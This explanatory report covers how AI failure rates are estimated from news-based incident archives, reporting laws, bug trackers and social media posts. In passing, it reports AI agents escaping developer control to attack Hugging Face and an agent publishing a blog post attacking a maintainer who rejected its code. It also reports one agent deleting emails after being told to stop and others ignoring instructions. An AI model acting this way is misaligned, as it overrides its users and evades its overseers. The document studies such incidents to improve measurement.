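# Estimating how often AI systems fail from indirect records

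## What is a failure rate, and why does nobody hold a direct record of it for AI?

The failure rate of an AI system is the share of its uses in which it goes wrong in a stated way, such as the fraction of a chatbot's answers that contain an invented fact, or the fraction of a coding agent's tasks that end with the loss of files the user wanted to keep. People outside the company that runs the system can almost never measure that share, and the company itself often has no ready figure. The public does have scattered proxy records made for other purposes, such as news stories, bug reports, court filings, and the test results that developers publish with their models. Estimating how often AI fails means working backwards from these records, much as criminologists estimate the number of crimes from police reports.

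A failure is an output or action that falls short of a standard set beforehand, whether or not it hurts anyone. "Incident" is narrower. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) use it for events that did harm and for near misses, which could have done harm but did not. They say the term had no agreed definition as of July 2025. A chatbot that gives a quiz player the wrong capital has failed without causing an incident. If a chatbot gives a nurse the wrong drug dose and the nurse catches the mistake, that is a near miss, which an archive that accepts only actual harm would leave out.

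Exposure is the number of opportunities for a failure to occur. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes it as "the opportunity for harm to occur". The base rate is the number of failures divided by exposure, so it can't be calculated from a count of failures alone. For example, ten failures in 100,000 conversations is a base rate of 1 in 10,000.

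### Per output, per decision or per patient

Michael Santoro, a professor of management at Santa Clara University, calls the lack of exposure figures the denominator problem. His paper *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (2026) treats medical AI as the hardest case, because even a hospital that logged everything would have to choose what to divide the number of failures by. It could count every model output, including risk scores that no clinician looks at. It could count only the decisions in which the system made a recommendation and a clinician responded. Or it could count patient encounters in which an AI system was running.

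A failure rate can vary widely depending on whether it is measured per output, per decision or per patient. Suppose a hospital treats 1,000 patients, the software produces 300 outputs for each of them, clinicians make five AI-assisted decisions per patient, and six patients come to harm through an AI error. The rate is 2 per 100,000 outputs, 120 per 100,000 assisted decisions, or 600 per 100,000 patients. All three rates are correct, but the rate per output can fall without any reduction in harm. If the vendor doubles the number of outputs by adding background risk scores, that rate halves even though the same six patients come to harm.

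Failure rates per output, per decision and per encounter are all difficult to obtain. Santoro notes that health IT systems cannot trace a patient's outcome to one output among hundreds, and that most electronic records do not flag which decisions had AI help. Better logging could add those flags. The rate per encounter is the easiest to approximate, but it gives a trivial use of AI the same weight as one that drove the diagnosis. Even a reliable rate per decision would not show whether the AI caused the harm, which requires a comparison with unassisted care.

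Driverless cars are the exception, because companies report collisions and regulators can divide the number of collisions by miles driven. For other uses of AI, Santoro finds either no agreed unit of use or one that nobody counts. There is no registry of synthetic media, so the number of deepfake frauds cannot be divided by the total number of synthetic items. Nearly every large American employer uses software to track job applicants, but the number of screening decisions involving AI is unknown because employers need not disclose them and vendors do not publish volumes.

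### From failures to records

The count in any archive is what remains of the failures after several losses. A simple model sets them out:

recorded count = exposure × failure rate × chance of being noticed × chance of being reported × chance of being archived

A failure is recorded only if it passes three steps. Somebody has to realise that the system went wrong. That person then has to tell someone, perhaps the company, a journalist or a regulator. An editor or clerk then has to accept the report and keep it where others can find it. The recording probability is the product of the chances of passing each step, where each chance applies only to failures that passed the step before.

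A chatbot that fails in 1 of every 1,000 sessions fails 10,000 times in 10 million sessions. If users notice 2,000 of those failures (20%) and report 100 of the ones they notice (5%), and the archive keeps half of the reports, it holds 50 records. The recording probability is 0.5%, and under-reporting accounts for the other 9,950 failures. An analyst who divided the 50 records by the 10 million sessions would estimate a failure rate of 1 in 200,000, which is too low by a factor of 200.

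Suppose use now doubles to 20 million sessions, and the share of noticed failures that users report doubles to 10%. The system fails 20,000 times, users notice 4,000 failures and report 400, and 200 of those reports enter the archive. The count has quadrupled, although the chatbot is exactly as reliable as before. If the developer had also halved the failure rate, the count would still have grown from 50 records to 100. Mengesha and colleagues make the same objection to raw incident counts, which they say mix people's readiness to report, the scale of use and the frequency of harm per use.

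A count on its own is compatible with almost any failure rate. Fifty records from 10 million sessions could also come from a chatbot that fails once in 100 sessions, if each failure has a 1 in 2,000 chance of being recorded. Statistical corrections exist, but all require more information or an assumption in its place.

### Which failures get through

Some failures are more likely than others to enter the archive, which creates selection bias. So far we have treated them all as equally likely. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 failures cause serious injury and 9,900 are nuisances, and the archive records 20% of the serious failures and 0.1% of the nuisances. It will hold 20 serious cases and about 10 nuisances. A reader of the archive would conclude that about two-thirds of failures are serious, when the true share is 1%.

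Severity is probably the strongest of these filters. Public databases draw mainly on news reports, which according to Mengesha and colleagues tilts them towards acute, dramatic events reported in English and away from chronic or diffuse harms. A chatbot that gives slightly bad financial advice to a million people in Indonesian could easily go unrecorded. Publicity also affects reporting. After a prominent lawsuit, journalists look for similar cases and users recognise their own experience in them, so reports rise whether or not failures do.

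Novelty also affects which failures get recorded, though its effect is harder to document. News outlets report the first fraud with a cloned voice but not the ten-thousandth, so the count in an archive that depends on news could level off just as a failure becomes routine. Mengesha and colleagues come close to this point when they argue that some harms, such as non-consensual sexual deepfakes, have become common enough that population surveys are a better way to measure them.

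The people affected by an AI failure may also be unable to notice it. A job applicant screened out by software, for example, will usually not know that software did it. Wei and Heim expect knowledge of AI incidents to be scattered among developers, the businesses that deploy their models, users and victims, so that any one reporting channel reaches only some of it.

Some failures also stay hidden. A confident false answer looks the same as a true one to someone who doesn't know the answer. People who misuse AI on purpose have good reason to keep quiet, and their failed attempts mostly go unreported. Even a large failure inside a well-equipped company can go unnoticed for days. In July 2026, hundreds of agents running on experimental OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open-source AI, for about two and a half days. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement,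 Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November, cites the company's claim that it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it. The complaint, which gives one side of a lawsuit, also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed earlier signs. But even on OpenAI's own account, the chance of someone inside the company noticing this large attack was low.

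Selection does less damage to trends than to levels. Compare two years, and the model becomes a product of ratios:

growth in records = growth in exposure × growth in failure rate × growth in recording probability

If the recording probability has stayed the same, the last factor is 1 and drops out, however small the probability was. For example, if records triple while use doubles, the failure rate has risen by 50%. The analyst needs to know how much use has grown, but not the absolute amount of use or the share of failures the archive catches. Mengesha and colleagues' method relies on this cancellation and assumes that the measurement protocol stays fixed.

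That proviso is hard to meet. A new reporting portal, a wave of press coverage or a better monitoring tool each changes the probability that a failure is recorded, and 2026 brought all three. The mix of failures can also change. Suppose that, in the example above, nuisances double while injuries stay at 100, and the probability of recording each kind stays the same. Total failures nearly double, from 10,000 to 19,900, but records rise only from about 30 to about 40. A trend is therefore most reliable when it covers one narrowly defined kind of failure.

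### Why no one keeps the direct record

The obvious source for a failure rate is production traffic, the conversations and tasks that a deployed model handles for real users. Companies hold the logs of this traffic, and outsiders can't inspect them. Mengesha and colleagues found that for most types of AI harm, even the amount of use is not public. A log contains what the user typed and what the model produced, so someone with access would still have to judge which outputs in a fair sample were failures.

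The organisations that best understand AI failures face the greatest legal risk if they write them down. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) looks back on eight years of running the AI Incident Database, a public archive that its founder expected companies and governments to join. They largely have not. A company that catalogues incidents documents the harms of its own product. Lawyers see a danger in this because a plaintiff must establish harm to sue for damages, and American courts can force a company to hand over its internal records in a process called discovery. McGregor points to a March 2026 trial in which a jury found Meta and Google liable over social media addiction, with roughly two thousand further lawsuits waiting on the outcome.

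Many companies collect what McGregor calls "incident analogues", such as user complaints, bug reports and notes on model flaws, which serve some of the same purposes as incident records without using the word "harm". McGregor advises having in-house lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements in a way that adds no liability. That may well make products safer, but it would do little to help outsiders estimate a failure rate. However, McGregor also tells the companies' lawyers that if the technology is getting safer, incident data is the best way to prove it.

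Governments could compel disclosure, but they face a similar conflict. Wei and Heim, who reviewed incident reporting in nine safety-critical American industries, observe that few reporting systems succeed both in helping an industry learn and in punishing it, because people do not volunteer reports to an agency that may fine them. McGregor adds that collecting data on security flaws has broad support, but collecting data on harms is politically harder because it increases the liabilities of powerful firms. H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in the US Congress in June 2026, would define the kinds of AI incident and open a path to federal reporting.

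### What the law makes companies report

Across the laws of the European Union, California and New York, two reporting duties are in force in December 2026, both for developers of the most advanced models. The first, in the EU's AI Act, requires providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" to report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. The Act's obligations for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, according to the law firm Cooley.

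A much wider EU duty to report incidents has yet to take effect. It covers "high-risk" systems, including software for hiring, education and access to essential services, and reports will go mainly to national authorities. The rules for these systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those inside regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Pinsent Masons, another law firm, lists incident reporting among the high-risk obligations. Forkast reports that in June 2026, shortly before the original start date, only nine of the 27 member states had fully designated their authorities. The public may still learn little once the duty applies. Mengesha and colleagues point out that nobody has a mandate to combine or publish the reports, and that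 the Act's definition of a serious incident excludes many harms that an ordinary reader would call serious.

California's Senate Bill 53 imposes the other duty in force, which took effect in January 2026. Its text, which Counsel Stack reproduces, gives a frontier developer 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority. Members of the public may also file reports. Because the deadline runs from discovery, a developer does not have to report a failure it never notices. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law.

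The reporting threshold is also very high. A California Assembly analysis describes the bill as aimed at catastrophic risks, meaning those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state judged the Hugging Face attack to fall short of the threshold. OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen the law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). *Trust but Verify* (Carnegie Endowment, 2026) treats the law as a way to generate evidence about AI risk, but still lists getting the government sufficient information on serious incidents among the tasks ahead.

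New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will give developers of frontier models 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to the state. The law defines frontier models as those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Loss of control of a model counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury, according to the statute's definitions, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). These reports, too, are exempt from public records law. Illinois has a similar law that takes effect in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

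Mengesha and colleagues found no other jurisdiction with mandatory AI incident reporting as of May 2026. Wei and Heim had counted China as one, because a 2023 regulation requires companies there to report "illegal content" to the government, but a count of illegal content would not measure how often AI systems fail.

No official count of AI incidents appears to be public yet. The first should come from California, whose Office of Emergency Services must produce an anonymised summary every year beginning on 1 January 2027. The statute requires the reporting form to ask for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the model was in internal use, but not how often the developer ran the model. Unless the office adds to these requirements, the summary will provide only the numerator of a failure rate.

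The closest thing to an official figure so far comes from a lawsuit. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI officials told the attorney general's office the company had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state also alleges that OpenAI refused to give details of "the full universe of incidents" it knew about. OpenAI replied that it had published a technical report and an independent one, notified the organisations affected, and created a framework for disclosing misalignment, meaning behaviour that goes against what the developer or user intended. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* (September 2026) is voluntary and came with six reports on behaviour from the preceding six months. These six reports can't be compared with the 80 alleged losses of control, because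 OpenAI chose which examples to publish and a misaligned action need not be a loss of control. The figure of 80 can't be converted into a rate without the number of test runs, since it would mean one loss of control in a hundred runs if there were 8,000 runs, but one in a million if there were 80 million.

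## What do incident databases built from news reports count and miss?

There is no official count of AI failures, so people who want a number usually turn to one of two public archives built mainly from news reports. Human editors run the AI Incident Database, which McGregor founded. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, uses software to compile its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. Both archives are growing fast, and journalists quote the growth. Booth (2026), in *TIME*, cites the AI Incident Database for a 50% yearly rise in reported incidents from 2022 to 2024. That rise doesn't show whether AI failed more often per use. For driverless cars, researchers can check the news record against the collision reports that California requires companies to file.

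### Reports, incidents and failures

The AI Incident Database accepts any "alleged harm or near harm event" involving an AI system. Members of the public submit news stories and other public documents, called reports, and editors decide whether each one describes a new incident or belongs with an existing one. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, found 962 incidents and 4,743 reports in the archive they downloaded in March 2025. Some incidents had a single report and one had 58, so a count of reports mostly measures press interest.

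Counting incidents removes that distortion but introduces another, because a single incident can contain thousands of failures. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Editors could treat it as one incident or as one per family. Incident 1585, in which Discord's moderation software reportedly banned more than 8,000 users by mistake, counts the same as Incident 1568, in which a delivery robot crashed into a Chicago bus shelter. Dividing the number of incidents by exposure would therefore not give a failure rate, even if the press covered everything.

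### Who does the looking

The AI Incident Database numbers incidents as editors add them. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, reports 148 new incident numbers for May to July 2026, compared with 101 for August to October 2025 in Atherton (2025). By mid-November 2026 the database's front page showed Incident 1828, which means editors had added about 210 incidents in the three and a half months since July. Over a year, the pace had risen from about 34 additions a month to about 60.

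Some of that increase comes from the editors' own work. Richards and colleagues found that a handful of people had submitted hundreds of reports each, and that the most prolific were current or former editors. Atherton describes how reports of manipulated media around Kosovo's election prompted a search of the local press, and then a search for earlier cases. At least 15 of the 148 new incidents concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people, compared with 11 worldwide in the category for chatbots and self-harm, violence or dangerous advice. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs.

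The totals for past years also change. The same batch includes a wrongful arrest from 2021, and Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) cautions that the database keeps revising earlier years. Two charts of "incidents in 2021" can therefore differ if they were made at different times.

### The automated alternative

The OECD monitor depends much less on what a few editors choose to read. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, it starts from Event Registry, a service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups them by the event they report. A small language model discards AI-related events that seem to involve no harm or danger. A larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The models then classify the individual articles,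 and the event gets the articles' most common label. To avoid duplicates, the software retrieves the ten existing entries with the most similar summaries, and another model checks whether the new event belongs with any of them.

The OECD's *AIM* page listed about 19,565 entries when the newest was dated 2 December 2026, up from about 17,048 in mid-September. It was adding some 33 entries a day, while the AI Incident Database added about two. Much of the gap comes from what each archive includes. The OECD counts hazards, meaning events that could plausibly lead to harm. Six of the nine entries dated 2 December are hazards, including one about Elon Musk warning in interviews that AI could wipe out humanity. The OECD is also less thorough at merging articles about the same event. It adds articles to an event's entry for only four days and acknowledges that later coverage is likely to become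 a separate entry, so a lawsuit that keeps returning to the news could count several times.

The OECD also changed this monitor's method in November 2024, from older machine-learning methods to language models, and has been reprocessing the earlier entries. Until it finishes, a rise in the count across that date could partly reflect the new method.

The OECD also publishes incidents and hazards as a share of all AI news events. An OECD presentation reported that the share was stable while the number of incidents rose, but the monitor's own page describes the share as falling. Using the share helps correct for the growth of AI journalism, but it doesn't account for how much AI is used. If stories about data centres and stock prices double, the share can fall even if AI systems fail just as often.

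Sorting incidents by type or severity requires further judgement. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* uses a language model to classify 1,600 incidents from the AI Incident Database by cause, risk and harm. It adds no incidents, so it also lacks whatever the database's editors missed. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports a pilot check in which two experts independently classified ten incidents. Their agreement on severity of harm was 0.31, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Several language models agreed with the experts' final consensus at least as well as the experts had agreed with each other, but the experts' own agreement was low. A chart showing a rise in severe incidents therefore depends on a category that two trained readers often apply differently.

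### Checking the news against California's collision reports

Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how well the AI Incident Database tracks a better record in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*. The result was unflattering, even though the database's founder, McGregor, co-wrote the paper.

One analysis used the database's 75 autonomous-vehicle incidents from July 2014 to February 2025, a span of 128 months, 57% of which had no incidents. The mean delay between an event and its report was 170 days, but a few very late reports raise that figure. The delay curve fitted to the data implies a median of about 17 days.

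The better record comes from California's Department of Motor Vehicles. According to *AVOID* (2023), a dataset of autonomous vehicle crashes, companies testing these vehicles in the state must report within ten days any collision that causes property damage, injury or death. They must also report the miles they drive. Abraham and colleagues compared the database with the state's collision reports from January 2019 to February 2025. (They give this as 85 months, but those dates span 74.) The database had 0 to 4 incidents a month, while the state received up to 22 collision reports a month.

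The correlation between the monthly counts was 0.123. A correlation of 1 means two series rise and fall in exact proportion, and 0 means they have no linear relationship. Squaring 0.123 gives about 0.015, so one series accounts for roughly 1.5% of the monthly variation in the other. Because news might arrive late, the team also shifted the series against each other by up to six months in both directions. The strongest correlation was 0.199, with the database two months behind. This was still not statistically significant, meaning unrelated series of this length could easily produce it by chance.

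They then compared phases. Their method, borrowed from the surveillance of epidemics, assigns each month to one of six stages, such as "rare occurrence", "rapid expansion" or "endemic and mitigated", according to the level and recent trend of the count. The two records put the same month in the same phase 15.3% of the time. Chance alone would give 9.7%, given how often each record uses each phase. Cohen's kappa expresses the improvement over chance as a share of the improvement that was possible:

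kappa = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

On this measure the database got about 6% of the way from guessing to perfect agreement.

In October 2023, a robotaxi run by Cruise struck a pedestrian and dragged the person 20 feet, and Cruise suspended operations. Its collisions in the state record fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. In the news record, average risk over the next six months was slightly higher than before, which Abraham and colleagues attribute to the surge in coverage. The rise was not statistically significant, but a reader could not have learned from the news series that one of the two main fleets had stopped operating.

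### Dividing by miles

The team used California's mileage figures to calculate an incident rate for December 2020 to November 2024. Over those four years, companies drove 23.4 million autonomous miles and the database recorded 39 incidents, or 1.67 per million miles. The monthly number of incidents was essentially flat, but the rate fell by 0.023 incidents per million miles each month.

Abraham and colleagues take this as a sign that growth in driving, rather than rising danger, accounts for the incidents. A falling rate is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The p-value is 0.274, which means that if the true rate had not changed, a slope at least this steep would still appear about 27% of the time. The estimated fall of about 1.1 incidents per million miles over the four years would be a large improvement if it were real, but with fewer than one incident a month, the data can't distinguish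 it from no change.

The rate also divides incidents from several jurisdictions by miles driven only in California, so the figure of 1.67 is not the incident rate of any actual fleet.

### Is it a fair comparison?

The same mismatch affects the correlation. The two records differ in at least three ways, each of which would weaken the correlation even if journalists were unbiased.

California's record of automated vehicle crashes covers only that state, and in practice a small part of it. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) analysed reports from 2014 to 2019 and found that 95% of the crashes happened in San Francisco, Mountain View and Palo Alto.

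The two sources also cover different vehicles. The 75 news incidents include some involving Teslas, whose driver-assistance software requires a human to supervise, and a case about the navigation app Waze and a wildfire. The state's record includes crashes in which a person was driving. Of the 233 reports in the 2021 study, 168 involved a car that had been in automatic mode.

Severity is the hardest to compare. California counts every collision that does any damage, and 62% of those 168 crashes were rear-end collisions. Many may involve no software failure, as when a human driver hits a robotaxi that has stopped to give way. The database, by contrast, includes near misses and allegations of misleading marketing, but only if somebody wrote about them. Its severity ratings don't resolve this, because the field that Abraham and colleagues used appears to rate impact on national security or society.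 None of the 75 incidents has the top rating, although they include fatal crashes.

How much of the mismatch could this explain? Possibly most of it. The state's 793 collision reports work out at roughly ten a month. Suppose that the standard deviation is five, which is a guess but fits a peak of 22, and that the press picks up a random 8% of collisions, which gives about the right number of incidents. For a random share *p* of a series with mean *m* and variance *V*, the expected correlation with the full series is

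r = √[ pV / ((1 − p)m + pV) ] = √[ 2 / (9.2 + 2) ] ≈ 0.42

So even an unbiased sample would correlate only moderately with the record it came from, because counts of zero, one or two a month vary mostly by chance. If half of the incidents came from other places or other kinds of vehicle, with unrelated timing, the expected correlation would drop to about 0.22. With 85 months of data, chance commonly shifts a correlation by 0.1 in either direction, so the observed 0.123 would not be surprising.

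The phase test was also limited to at most 39 matches in 85 months, because the database had no incidents in the other 46. The method automatically labels months without incidents "no evidenced occurrence", a label that never appears in the state's record. Thirteen months matched, against about eight expected by chance.

The monthly news count is still a poor guide to collisions in California, because the noise and the mixed coverage also affect anyone who uses the database. But the low correlation is not a good measure of media bias. A fairer test would include only Californian incidents involving the vehicles that the state regulates, and compare quarters or years instead of months.

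### Reading the reports instead of counting them

Abraham and colleagues conclude instead that people who know an industry can learn things from the reports that statistical analysis can't show. They set aside Tesla and focused on California. They assumed that no company would knowingly make its cars more dangerous, so that risk to the public would depend mainly on miles driven. On that basis, they identified three turning points in the reports: Waymo's first incident in February 2016; Cruise's arrival as a serious competitor, marked by a crash in June 2022; and Cruise's exit in October 2023.

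The last two roughly match shifts in the state's record, where an algorithm that detects changes in the average level found breaks in December 2021 and August 2023. This gives some support for expert reading, but less than a real trial would, because the paper did not use an independent panel that had never seen the collision data. The result also depends heavily on the assumption about safety, which rules out in advance that cars became more dangerous per mile, the kind of change a failure rate is supposed to reveal. The paper acknowledges that its experts identify changes in deployment rather than in underlying risk.

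### Deepfakes, where nothing can check the answer

The same paper applies its method to 296 deepfake incidents from March 2017 to September 2025. The team had no count of deepfakes to divide by, so they used GitHub stars, which users click to bookmark or endorse a coding project, as a proxy for exposure. They added up the stars of eight popular deepfake programs, halving the weight of each star every 24 months. They then used a regression to predict each month's incidents from this index, Google searches for "deepfake", and a smooth time trend, and counted incidents above the prediction as excess risk.

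Excess risk jumped in March 2022 and stayed high for the remaining 43 months, whereas the raw count did not rise sharply until 2023. Abraham and colleagues call the signal robust because a shift from low to high risk still appears when they change the half-life of the stars and other settings. The date of the shift is less certain. When they re-ran the analysis with half-lives of 6, 12 and 24 months, the main break fell in February 2022 twice and in September 2021 once. In a more detailed version, risk rises above its historical average only in January 2023.

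This robustness is limited evidence that the results are accurate, because all the versions use the same news reports and the same eight programs, and an error in either would affect all of them. The main driverless-car classifications were also stable when the team varied the settings, but they did not match California's record.

Stars are a doubtful measure of use. Each star records one person's interest in a program, whether that person goes on to make no deepfakes or thousands. The index also misses people who use commercial apps. The programs the paper names swap faces, so a wave of voice-cloning fraud would add incidents without raising the exposure estimate.

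The choice of denominator can reverse the conclusion. From February to September 2025, the database recorded 13.2 deepfake incidents a month, the highest rate of any period identified in the detailed version. But the number of stars had also multiplied, so the adjusted risk was close to its historical average. Abraham and colleagues leave open whether deepfakes had become less risky relative to their use or the index had simply grown faster than the incidents.

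## What can bug trackers and publicly shared transcripts reveal?

A coding agent that deletes the wrong folder will rarely make the news, but the folder's owner may file a bug report or post a screenshot. Both kinds of record reflect ordinary use better than news archives do. A bug tracker is a list, usually public for open-source software, where users report faults in a program and its maintainers respond. A transcript is the text of a session with an AI system. Some people share one when something odd happens, and a few programmers let a logging tool publish all their sessions. Bug trackers and screenshots lack the denominator needed to calculate a failure rate, but a full set of sessions provides it because it includes those in which nothing went wrong.

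### From a failure to a bug report

Users file a bug report only if they notice a failure, blame the tool for it and think it worth reporting, so most of the model's own mistakes never reach a bug tracker. In *Engineering Pitfalls in AI Coding Tools*, Zhang, Uddin and colleagues (2026) studied reports about Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. They count a model's occasional wrong answer as a bug only if the tool fails consistently on prompts with the same meaning, and they note that users rarely report such answers. The most common symptoms in their data are errors in calls to other software (18.3%), terminal problems (14%) and failed commands (12.7%). Bug trackers therefore mostly describe problems in the software around the model and would be a poor source for estimating how often an agent misleads its user.

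An easier way to complain may reveal more of the model's behaviour. *Wink* (2026) describes a coding tool with "Like" and "Dislike" buttons, whose developers read the sessions that users disliked. The problems they describe include agents that ignored instructions, made changes nobody had asked for, or got stuck repeating the same step. But users still won't click "Dislike" for failures they don't notice.

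A few people can also file a large share of a tracker's reports. For *Characterizing Visual Accessibility Issues in AI Developer Tools*, Haque (2026) collected 600 reports of problems that affect blind, low-vision and colour-blind programmers across five AI coding tools. Five people filed 44.3% of the 122 reports about GitHub Copilot. For each of the other tools, the five most active reporters filed between 7.2% and 14.0% of the reports. If Copilot's top five had stopped reporting, its count could have dropped by almost half without any change in the product.

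### Labels, duplicates and closures

Zhang and colleagues downloaded the closed issues labeled "bug", then checked them by hand. An issue is any entry in the tracker, including requests for new features.

| Tool | All issues | Closed and labelled as bugs | Kept after checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 14,804 | 3,536 | 2,343 |
| Codex | 3,883 | 1,897 | 1,192 |
| Gemini CLI | 7,988 | 618 | 329 |
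| Total | 26,675 | 6,051 | 3,864 |

Closed issues labelled as bugs make up 49% of Codex's issues but only 8% of Gemini CLI's. By that count, Gemini CLI had a third as many bugs as Codex, although its users had opened twice as many issues. Some of the gap may be real, but Zhang and colleagues warn that labelling practices vary between projects.

The manual check removed 2,187 of the 6,051 labelled bugs, or 36%. Some described obsolete versions, some were tests that the developers had created themselves, and some came from users who had misused or misconfigured the tool. Others were duplicates, which someone estimating a failure rate may not want to remove, because ten reports of the same defect record ten failures. Software engineers remove duplicates because they want a list of things to fix, but this makes the list less useful for measuring how often the tool fails.

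The check also missed bugs that were still open or had no label; it caught only labelled issues that weren't bugs. If one in ten of the other 20,624 issues described a genuine bug, the total of 3,864 would rise by more than half.

Closing an issue doesn't necessarily mean that anyone confirmed the problem, fixed it, or even read the report. In Haque's sample of 263 accessibility reports for Claude Code, automated accounts closed 73.8%. Only 11.3% of the closed reports were marked "completed", compared with 58% to 67% for Copilot, Codex and OpenCode, an open-source coding agent. Bots closed reports after a median of 29.4 days, possibly because of an inactivity rule, though Haque did not examine the rules. Maintainers took part in 4.2% of the Claude Code discussions. Accessibility reports may get less attention than reports of lost files, for example, so these figures might not hold for the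 whole tracker.

Maintainers' verdicts would be a better guide if more reports received one. In *Copilot or Culprit?*, Liu, Lyu and colleagues (2026) used language models, with human checks, to classify the 120,918 bug reports that 101 open-source projects received from the start of 2024 to the end of September 2026. Most of these projects are not AI tools, but they show how trackers work in general. Maintainers had reached a definite verdict on 68,773 reports (57%) and had confirmed 25.51% of all reports as valid. The share of reports that describe a real bug could therefore be anywhere from about 26%, if every undecided report is mistaken, to about 69%, if every one is genuine.

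### Surges

The number of reports can jump for reasons unrelated to reliability. Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, followed five coding agents from their launches in 2025 until February 2026. Gemini CLI received 9,951 issues in 224 days, OpenCode 8,621 in 278 days and Codex 5,574 in 293 days. OpenCode received 3,103 of its issues, more than a third, in January 2026 alone. The researchers attribute issue volume to a mixture of release frequency, user adoption and maintainer capacity. OpenCode was putting out 18 releases a week, and without the number of users or sessions, it is impossible to tell whether the product got worse in January or more people used it.

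Counts of open issues are no more reliable. In December 2025, maintainers and bots closed 5,951 issues for Microsoft's code editor VS Code in an end-of-year clean-up. The count of open issues would fall sharply that month whether or not the bugs had been fixed.

Even when a product does get worse, users often blame the model, but the cause may be a change in the software that gives the model its instructions and tools. Ben Sghaier and colleagues tested 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, another coding agent, while keeping the model fixed. Each release attempted the same 50 programming tasks twice. The share solved varied from 23% to 39%, with no significant trend. Researchers could not tell from complaints that "the model got worse" which component had changed, or whether the user had simply moved on to harder tasks.

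AI is also changing who finds bugs. According to Liu and colleagues, the share of reports with known or suspected AI involvement grew from 0.7% in 2024 to 8.3% in the third quarter of 2026. In most of these reports, AI helped a person diagnose or write up a problem they had run into. But reports of bugs discovered by AI rose from 23 in 2025 to 372 in the first nine months of 2026. About half of these came from reading source code and only 13.9% from using the software, compared with 65.7% of the reports with no known AI involvement. A fault that an agent spots in the code may never have affected anyone. As such reports become common, the number of bugs in a tracker will be a less reliable guide to how often users run into problems.

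The quality of reports has been just as unstable. Liu and colleagues report that curl, a widely used program for transferring data, stopped paying for security reports in January 2026 after the share that proved to be real vulnerabilities fell below 5%. By April that share had recovered to around 16%. Applying January's share to April's reports would have underestimated the number of real vulnerabilities by a factor of about three.

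### 698 incidents on X

People also complain about AI systems on social media. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London tried to turn these posts into a time series. They searched X for evidence of AI "scheming", which they define as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. Their total also includes "scheming-related" behaviour that is misaligned but not covert, such as openly ignoring an instruction.

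Their procedure had four steps:

1. They collected 3,391,950 posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026. Each post mentioned AI, contained a word suggesting scheming or a strong reaction, and had an image or a link to a chat.
2. A cheap language model discarded the posts that seemed irrelevant, with instructions to keep anything doubtful. This left 183,420.
3. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, read the text and screenshots and scored each post from 0 to 9. A score of 5 required clear evidence of misaligned or covert behaviour for which a mundane explanation was less plausible. At least that score went to 895 posts.
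4. Software grouped posts about the same event, and the researchers reviewed 14 viral cases by hand. The result was 698 distinct incidents.

The highest-scoring incident, the only one to reach 8, involved an agent that offered a code change to matplotlib, a popular charting library. When a volunteer maintainer rejected the change, the agent published a blog post attacking him. Other incidents were more ordinary. In one, an agent kept deleting emails after its user had told it to stop.

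The researchers found 65 incidents in the first month and 319 in the last, 4.9 times as many. To check whether people were simply talking more about the subject, they compared this growth with two measures of the general conversation, both of which grew more slowly. Posts that passed the first screen increased 1.7-fold, from 31,159 to 53,449, and posts that combined AI with a negative reaction increased 1.3-fold.

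However, both comparison series measure discussion rather than use. Several new coding models came out during these five months, along with OpenClaw, an open-source framework for running agents. An agent with access to someone's email can misbehave in ways that a chatbot can't. If agent use tripled and users became 1.6 times as likely to post a screenshot when something went wrong, reported incidents would rise nearly fivefold even if the failure rate stayed constant. Shaffer Shane and colleagues accept that they can't separate these causes, and say that estimating how prone models are to scheme would require the total number of interactions.

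### How many of the 698 are real?

Rare events are hard to count with an imperfect classifier because even a low false-positive rate can produce a large share of the reports. If Claude Opus 4.6 wrongly gave a score of 5 or more to 0.2% of the 183,420 screened posts, it would produce about 367 spurious reports, or 41% of the 895 reports.

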